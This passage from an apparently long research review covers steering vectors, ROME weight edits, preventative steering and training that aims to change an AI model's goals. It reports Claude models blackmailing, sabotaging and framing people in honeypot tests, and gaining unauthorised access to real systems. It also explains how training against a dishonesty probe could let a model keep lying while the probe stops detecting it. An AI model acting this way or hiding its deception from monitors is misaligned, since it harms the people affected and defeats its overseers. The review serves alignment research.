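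The results are evidence that a vector from one narrow subject can weaken refusals in many others. They don't show that an innocent edit can cause broad misalignment, because the vector came from a model trained on insecure code, and vectors from models trained on secure code had no comparable effect. The two tests also consist of direct requests for harmful help, whereas emergent misalignment usually refers to bad behaviour that nobody asked for.

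### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

A developer who wants to change a model's behaviour could also just write an instruction or retrain the model. *AxBench* (2025) compared steering with both alternatives on 500 concepts that a model's replies should express. It scores each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept (C), answers the request (I) and reads fluently (F), then combines the scores:

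overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A reply that scores 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Some recent steering methods score higher than prompting on this measure, but it doesn't measure side effects on knowledge, reasoning and safety.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added tests of these and compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. Any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. The table gives some results for the smaller model, on the same 0-to-2 scales. A-PSR is a steering method that learns how strongly to push at each token, and LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of added weights.

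| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

Replies steered with A-PSR expressed the concepts most strongly, but they were less relevant to the request than replies from prompting or LoRA. Many of the experiments on goals and motivations used the simple difference of means. Its replies expressed the concepts least strongly of the four methods and lost the most fluency, although they lost slightly less relevance than LoRA's in English. For requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, replies from the steering methods in the table still expressed the concepts about as strongly, but became less relevant.

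These results don't settle which method is best for changing a model's goal. The benchmark tests whether a model expresses a concept, which is closer to talking about weddings than to planning one. Prompting also works only to the extent that the model follows instructions. Wentworth's proposal is meant for models whose goals might conflict with their instructions, and the benchmark contains no such models.

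### Testing whether an effect is specific to the vector

The usual control, a random vector of the same length, may disturb a model much more or much less than the vector being tested. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of the vectors until they all disturbed the model equally on unrelated prompts.

One audit examined a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with mistaken users. It compared this vector with 320 vectors of each of three kinds. The first kind was random. The second was a random combination of the eight directions along which the activations varied most. The third was computed like the original vector, but after randomly swapping which answer in each training pair counted as the good one.

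The audited vector raised the model's preference for the intended answers by 4.23 on average. No vector of the first two kinds matched this, although the completely random ones averaged 1.12, over a quarter of the effect. Four of the vectors with swapped labels had a larger effect, too many to pass the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance. But all four pointed in nearly the same direction as the audited vector. The training pairs differed largely along one line, so swapping labels often produced a vector close to the original or its opposite. Failing this comparison is therefore weak evidence against the audited vector.

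Luo and colleagues tested steering vectors for Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on prompts in which the user was wrong about a fact and on matching prompts in which the user was right. They scored each model in two ways, giving four results. In all four, steering favoured the correct answer when the user was wrong, but in three it also favoured the wrong answer when the user was right. The vectors therefore seemed to promote disagreement with the user more than accuracy.

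The exception was one of the two scores for Qwen. When human raters judged written replies, only DeepSeek's vector passed, raising the share of correct replies to mistaken users by 17 percentage points without making the model worse when the user was right. So the same vector can pass or fail depending on how researchers measure its effect.

### Steering throughout a long task

Most of these experiments measured a single answer or a short reply, and Luo and colleagues limited written replies to 64 tokens. An agent may make hundreds of decisions toward one goal, so small failure rates matter more. Suppose a vector pushes the wrong way on 3% of decisions, the lowest rate Braun found for any behaviour. Over 100 independent decisions, the chance of at least one wrong push is about 95%. At the average rate of a third, about 33 of the pushes would be wrong. A wrong push changes the outcome only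 when the options are close, but some actions, such as deleting a file, may be irreversible.

No single steering strength is likely to suit every step of a task. Steering that is strong enough to change a confident choice may spoil the text at the next step, where the model was already undecided. Side effects could also build up, because the agent reads its own earlier output. If steering makes one step slightly less relevant or thorough, the next step starts from worse material.

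An editor could steer only when the goal matters, but would then need a reliable way to detect those moments. Some models also resist steering as they write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards an irrelevant topic. While still being steered, the model explicitly corrected itself and improved its answer in 3.8% of replies.

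To test whether an edited goal persists, researchers could keep the edit active throughout a task in which the goal calls for different actions at different stages. They should compare the results with those from the unedited model given the goal in its prompt, since the edit is worth its side effects only if it does something an instruction can't.

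## Lasting changes through weight edits and training

Steering works only while something adds the vector to the model's activations. The simplest way to make the change permanent is to store the vector in the model as a constant that one layer always adds. Copies of the model then include the change, but the model still behaves exactly as it did under steering, with the same side effects. Other methods change how the model computes its activations. They rewrite chosen weights, as the Craftax experiment did by copying weights from a retrained agent, or they change what the model learns in training.

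### Rewriting a fact

The best-known method for directly editing a language model's weights is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. Then they restored the original activations, one layer and token at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the middle MLP layers.

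ROME treats the second weight matrix W of such a layer as a memory. The matrix receives a key k, which identifies the subject, and returns a value Wk, which holds what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method takes the subject's key k\*, searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the weights to

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

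The edit adds the difference between the desired value and the current one, in proportion to how well an incoming key matches the subject's key. The matrix C records how keys vary in ordinary text, which helps keep the edit from disturbing other memories. The change is "rank-one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and how often it still ranked the right answer higher for similar subjects the edit should not have affected.

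| Method | New fact | New fact, rephrased | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |

Even a successful edit has unintended effects. After the researchers edited a model to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, it wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will produce new facts that are plausible but probably false. The edits also work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it when asked for a landmark in Seattle, and changing that takes a second edit.

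The formula also shows why repeated edits can interfere with one another. For any other key k, the edit adds this fraction of the same correction:

s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction is 1 for the Space Needle's key and 0 for a key that has nothing in common with it. If it is 0.05 for a previously edited fact, that fact's value shifts by 5% of the new correction. One such shift may not matter, but hundreds could add up. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying one fact at a time, and developed a separate method for editing many.

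### From facts to goals

ROME's edits carried over best to rephrased prompts when made around layer 18, close to the layers that tracing had identified. This suggested that researchers should first find where a model stores something and then edit it there. But Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that the tracing results for a fact are almost no help in predicting which layer is best for editing it. This can happen because all the layers add to the same residual stream, so one layer can override what another contributes. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. For Wentworth's proposal, finding where a model represents its goal might therefore not be enough to identify which weights to change.

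*CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME and other fact editors to moral judgements, mainly in GPT-2 XL. ROME takes its key from the last token of the phrase that describes an action. This brings fact editing closer to editing values, but changing what a model writes about an action named in the prompt is still far from changing what the model does, because an agent can break a promise without ever using the word "promise".

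A rank-one edit has the right form for Byrnes's plan to attach a high value to a concept. The key would be the activations that represent the concept, and the new value would include something like Gemma's preference vector. Judging by ROME's limits, an edit keyed to "tea" might make the model favour tea when someone offers it but not mention tea when asked what to drink. The edit would also partly affect related keys, so the model might come to favour teapots too.

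Such an edit would be hard to hide. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one structure of a ROME update can help identify the edited layer. An auditor could use this to check a model for goals inserted in the same way.

### Adding an unwanted trait during training

Training can change behaviours that no single key would cover, but it often teaches a model more than the developers intended, as in emergent misalignment. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, proposed a way to prevent this with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as evil or sycophancy.

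Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) independently tested preventative steering in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They had a model answer questions under an "evil" and a "helpful" system prompt, kept the answers that fitted the prompt, and computed the difference between the mean activations for the two sets. They then added a multiple of this vector at one layer throughout fine-tuning and removed it afterwards.

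Adding an evil vector to a model's activations during training can keep the training from making the model more evil. Suppose fitting the training data requires a shift of 4 along the evil direction. In ordinary training, the weights learn the whole shift. If a researcher adds 4 to the activations during training, they already fit the data, so the weights don't learn the shift, and the model returns to normal after the vector is removed. If the researcher adds 6, the weights learn −2 to compensate, and the model is less evil after the vector is removed than it was before training.

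Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four kinds of subtly harmful answers. In the table, "general" is the share of answers to open-ended questions that were misaligned, and "same subject" is that share for new questions like those in training.

| Training data | General: ordinary training | General: with vector | Same subject: ordinary training | Same subject: with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
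| Code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Preventative steering cut general misalignment by about 97% on average, but the model still learned the narrow behaviour in full only when the training data was code. With the other three kinds of data, the vector blocked much of what the examples taught, good or bad. It interfered less with harmless fine-tuning. Training on questions in Faroese, for instance, worked slightly better with the vector than without it.

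Adding the evil vector did much more harm during reinforcement learning. Training without it raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on maths problems from 66% to 91%, but accuracy stayed at 66% when the vector was added at a strength of 1 and fell to 38% at a strength of 5. Training with a prompt that told the model to be evil still reached 91%, so the harm seems to come from the added vector rather than from the evil character.

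A method that uses no internal features did best overall. Kaczér and colleagues mixed 5% ordinary, harmless examples into the training data, choosing ones to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did. They left out refusals because including them had made the model's answers less coherent. This cut general misalignment by about 94% while still letting the model learn the narrow task. Mixing in harmless examples didn't hinder reinforcement learning either. Most of the study's scores come from single runs.

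### How well the method holds up

Preventative steering can do less damage than steering a finished model. Chen and Andy Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training. This also made it hallucinate more, perhaps because a model has little basis for distinguishing new facts from invented ones when its original training included neither. Ordinary training raised its accuracy on the new facts from 6% to 93%. Steering the trained model until it hallucinated no more than before this training cut accuracy to 37%, whereas preventative steering reduced hallucination as much and left accuracy at 79%.

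On harmless medical data, where there was no bad trait to prevent, the method reduced sycophancy and hallucination from their normal levels to about zero. This would be expected if the weights learn to compensate for the added vector. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed.

General knowledge scores are a poor guide to safety, though. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data that encouraged hallucination and increased preventative steering with a hallucination vector from 0 to 3. MMLU accuracy and coherence stayed nearly flat, but the share of harmful requests in HarmBench that the models complied with fell from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 91% to 6% in Qwen2.5-14B. The vector changed refusals much more than hallucination, as hallucination scores stayed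 at 70% or above.

In this case the side effect made the models safer, probably because training on the hallucination data had weakened their refusals and the vector counteracted that. A sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with the unsafe requests in one benchmark rose from 42% to 59%, but the score for harmful answers on another fell from 67% to 61%. These were also single runs. Tang and colleagues steered only one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may help explain why hallucination fell so much less.

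Reversing the method by subtracting the vector during training can give a model a trait, because the weights have to produce more of it themselves. In *Preventative Steering has Advantages over Inoculation*, Samyani, Azarbal and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths answers split equally between Spanish, French and German. Subtracting the Spanish vector made the finished model use much more Spanish. Subtraction also increased sycophancy in one experiment and misalignment in another, but it did not increase misalignment in a model trained on obviously false answers.

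This comes closer than steering to installing a trait through its feature, because the change stays in the weights. But training may do little more than make the weights replace what the researcher removed. The vector is the same at every token, so the result could resemble the stored constant from the start of this section. Speaking more Spanish also wouldn't pass the coffee test.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, another method from 2025, deletes a chosen direction during training instead of adding it. If v has length 1, the deletion can be written as

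h′ = h − (v·h)v

Learning a shift along v then doesn't help the model, because the formula removes the shift before later layers can use it. In the example above, the model would have to fit the data without the evil direction. It might do this by learning only the narrow task, as the researcher hopes, or by expressing the same trait along another direction. The method also stops the model from using the direction for legitimate purposes during training, such as understanding a villain in a story.

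### Traits that return in the right context

A model may still be able to show a trait that training has suppressed. Most of the evidence concerns inoculation prompting, in which every training prompt includes an instruction to show the bad trait, and the instruction is left out after training. The idea is the same as in preventative steering. The prompt already accounts for the behaviour, so training does less to make it the model's default.

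*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models whose training data would normally lead them to identify as Hitler. During training, the researchers told the models to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. Without a system prompt, none of the finished models identified as Hitler. With the training instruction, the rate of identifying as Hitler was 90%, and it was also high with slight rewordings of the instruction that kept its meaning.

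In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts were more likely to bring back a suppressed behaviour if they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The result is a correlation, based on two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

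Preventative steering doesn't tie the trait to a phrase a user might type. Samyani and colleagues found that it generally left models less likely to show the trait when prompted for it, although in one experiment the two methods did about equally well on the inoculation prompt. A commenter pointed out that their tests of emergent misalignment used only eight questions, and even the unprotected models gave misaligned answers just 1.4% and 2.6% of the time. A fall to zero from rates that low is weak evidence, but the language and sycophancy experiments don't have this problem.

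### Teaching a model why

Developers can also try to change a model's motives through ordinary training, without editing its features directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic tried to stop Claude from blackmailing people, sabotaging research and framing others for crimes in fictional tests. They call these tests honeypots because each tempts the model with an unethical way to achieve its goal.

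The researchers first tried the obvious approach, training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant resists the temptation. They then tried examples in which the assistant also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation. They generated these answers with an extra instruction to think carefully about ethics, which they removed before training. Finally, they used conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The table shows the average rate of misconduct across the three kinds of honeypot.

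| Training examples | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Assistant resists temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Assistant resists and explains its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Assistant advises a user on a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice conversations are the most interesting case because the assistant in them has no tools, no goal of its own to protect and nothing to sabotage. A model that had only learned to recognise honeypots and behave well in them would gain nothing from this training. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated test of misbehaviour than the models trained on honeypots, though it was trained on far less text.

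The advice conversations reduced misconduct because of what the answers said, not just because they were about ethics. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, misconduct was 19%, almost as high as with no training.

In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers think Claude had partly treated the honeypots as the opening of a drama and acted like the AIs in science fiction. Misconduct was more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. If so, training on the stories changes which character the model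 plays, which resembles moving it along the assistant axis.

The gains lasted through later reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. But the tests measured only behaviour, so they can't show whether a model has acquired a new motive or become better at recognising when an existing one applies. The trained models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they hadn't fully adopted the character.

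Later events showed that serious problems remained. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses cybersecurity tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. It blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. This willingness is close to what the honeypots were designed to detect.

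In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' honeypot training also had narrow effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on honeypot scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Some training data generalise much better than others, and developers test to find out which.

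The same problem makes benchmark gains hard to interpret. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude, working on its own, found training methods that improved models' scores for ten kinds of misbehaviour without making them less capable. But training directly on honeypots also improved the score it targeted, so the new methods need to be tested in situations very different from the benchmarks.

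### When a feature becomes a training target

Internal features could help here, because they might reveal whether training has changed a motive or only a habit. It is then tempting to train on the features as well. Suppose a probe w detects dishonesty, and developers train a model to minimise

task loss + λ(w·h)

where λ sets how much the probe's reading counts. When the model lies, its activations are (3, 0), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Training could lower the reading to 0 by stopping the lies. It could also move the signal to (0, 3) and adjust the later layers to read it there. The model would then lie as before, and the developers would have lost the probe that could have told them.

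The loss would matter more now than a few years ago. Lindsey reports that recent models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so developers need to inspect activations to catch problems that no longer show up in the text.

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the interpretability company Goodfire agrees that simple versions of training against a probe fail in this way. It also says that blocking the part of each weight update that corresponds to an unwanted feature eventually fails, because the model learns another way to express the feature. For example, if the training data consist of maths solutions written in pirate speak, the model will still learn to talk like a pirate even if the pirate directions are removed from the updates.

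Goodfire's first reply is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training writes an answer, the frozen copy reads it, and the probe's reading of the copy becomes the reward. Training can't move the signal to a new direction in the copy, so the model can change its score only by changing what it writes. Goodfire used this method to reduce hallucinations and says it kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. More surprisingly, the probe still worked on the trained model itself. The model could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy, and hallucination may be an easier case than deception, where a model might have a reason to avoid the probe.

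The second reply is to leave the training objective unchanged, as preventative steering does. This method never rewards a low reading on the vector, so training doesn't directly push the model to hide the trait. Preventative steering could still change what the vector means, because the weights can compensate by producing less of the trait before the steered layer or by making later layers respond less to the vector. In the second case, a high reading after training would no longer predict the behaviour it used to.

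Adding the vector back to a finished model could help distinguish these cases. Samyani and colleagues did this in their misalignment experiments, but the vector had little effect even on the original model, so the test couldn't show much. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in a model's training could still steer the finished chat model, which suggests that ordinary training doesn't quickly change what such directions mean. The evidence was weaker for the trait "evil" in Apertus-8B, where vectors from most of the early training barely worked on the chat version. None of this evidence involved training aimed at the vectors themselves.

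Goodfire also suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and a different set for testing. This helps only if the tools rely on different information. If a probe and a sparse autoencoder feature both read the first coordinate in the example above, both would miss the signal once it moved to the second. Developers could test for this by training a model to evade the first tool and checking whether the second still detects the lies.
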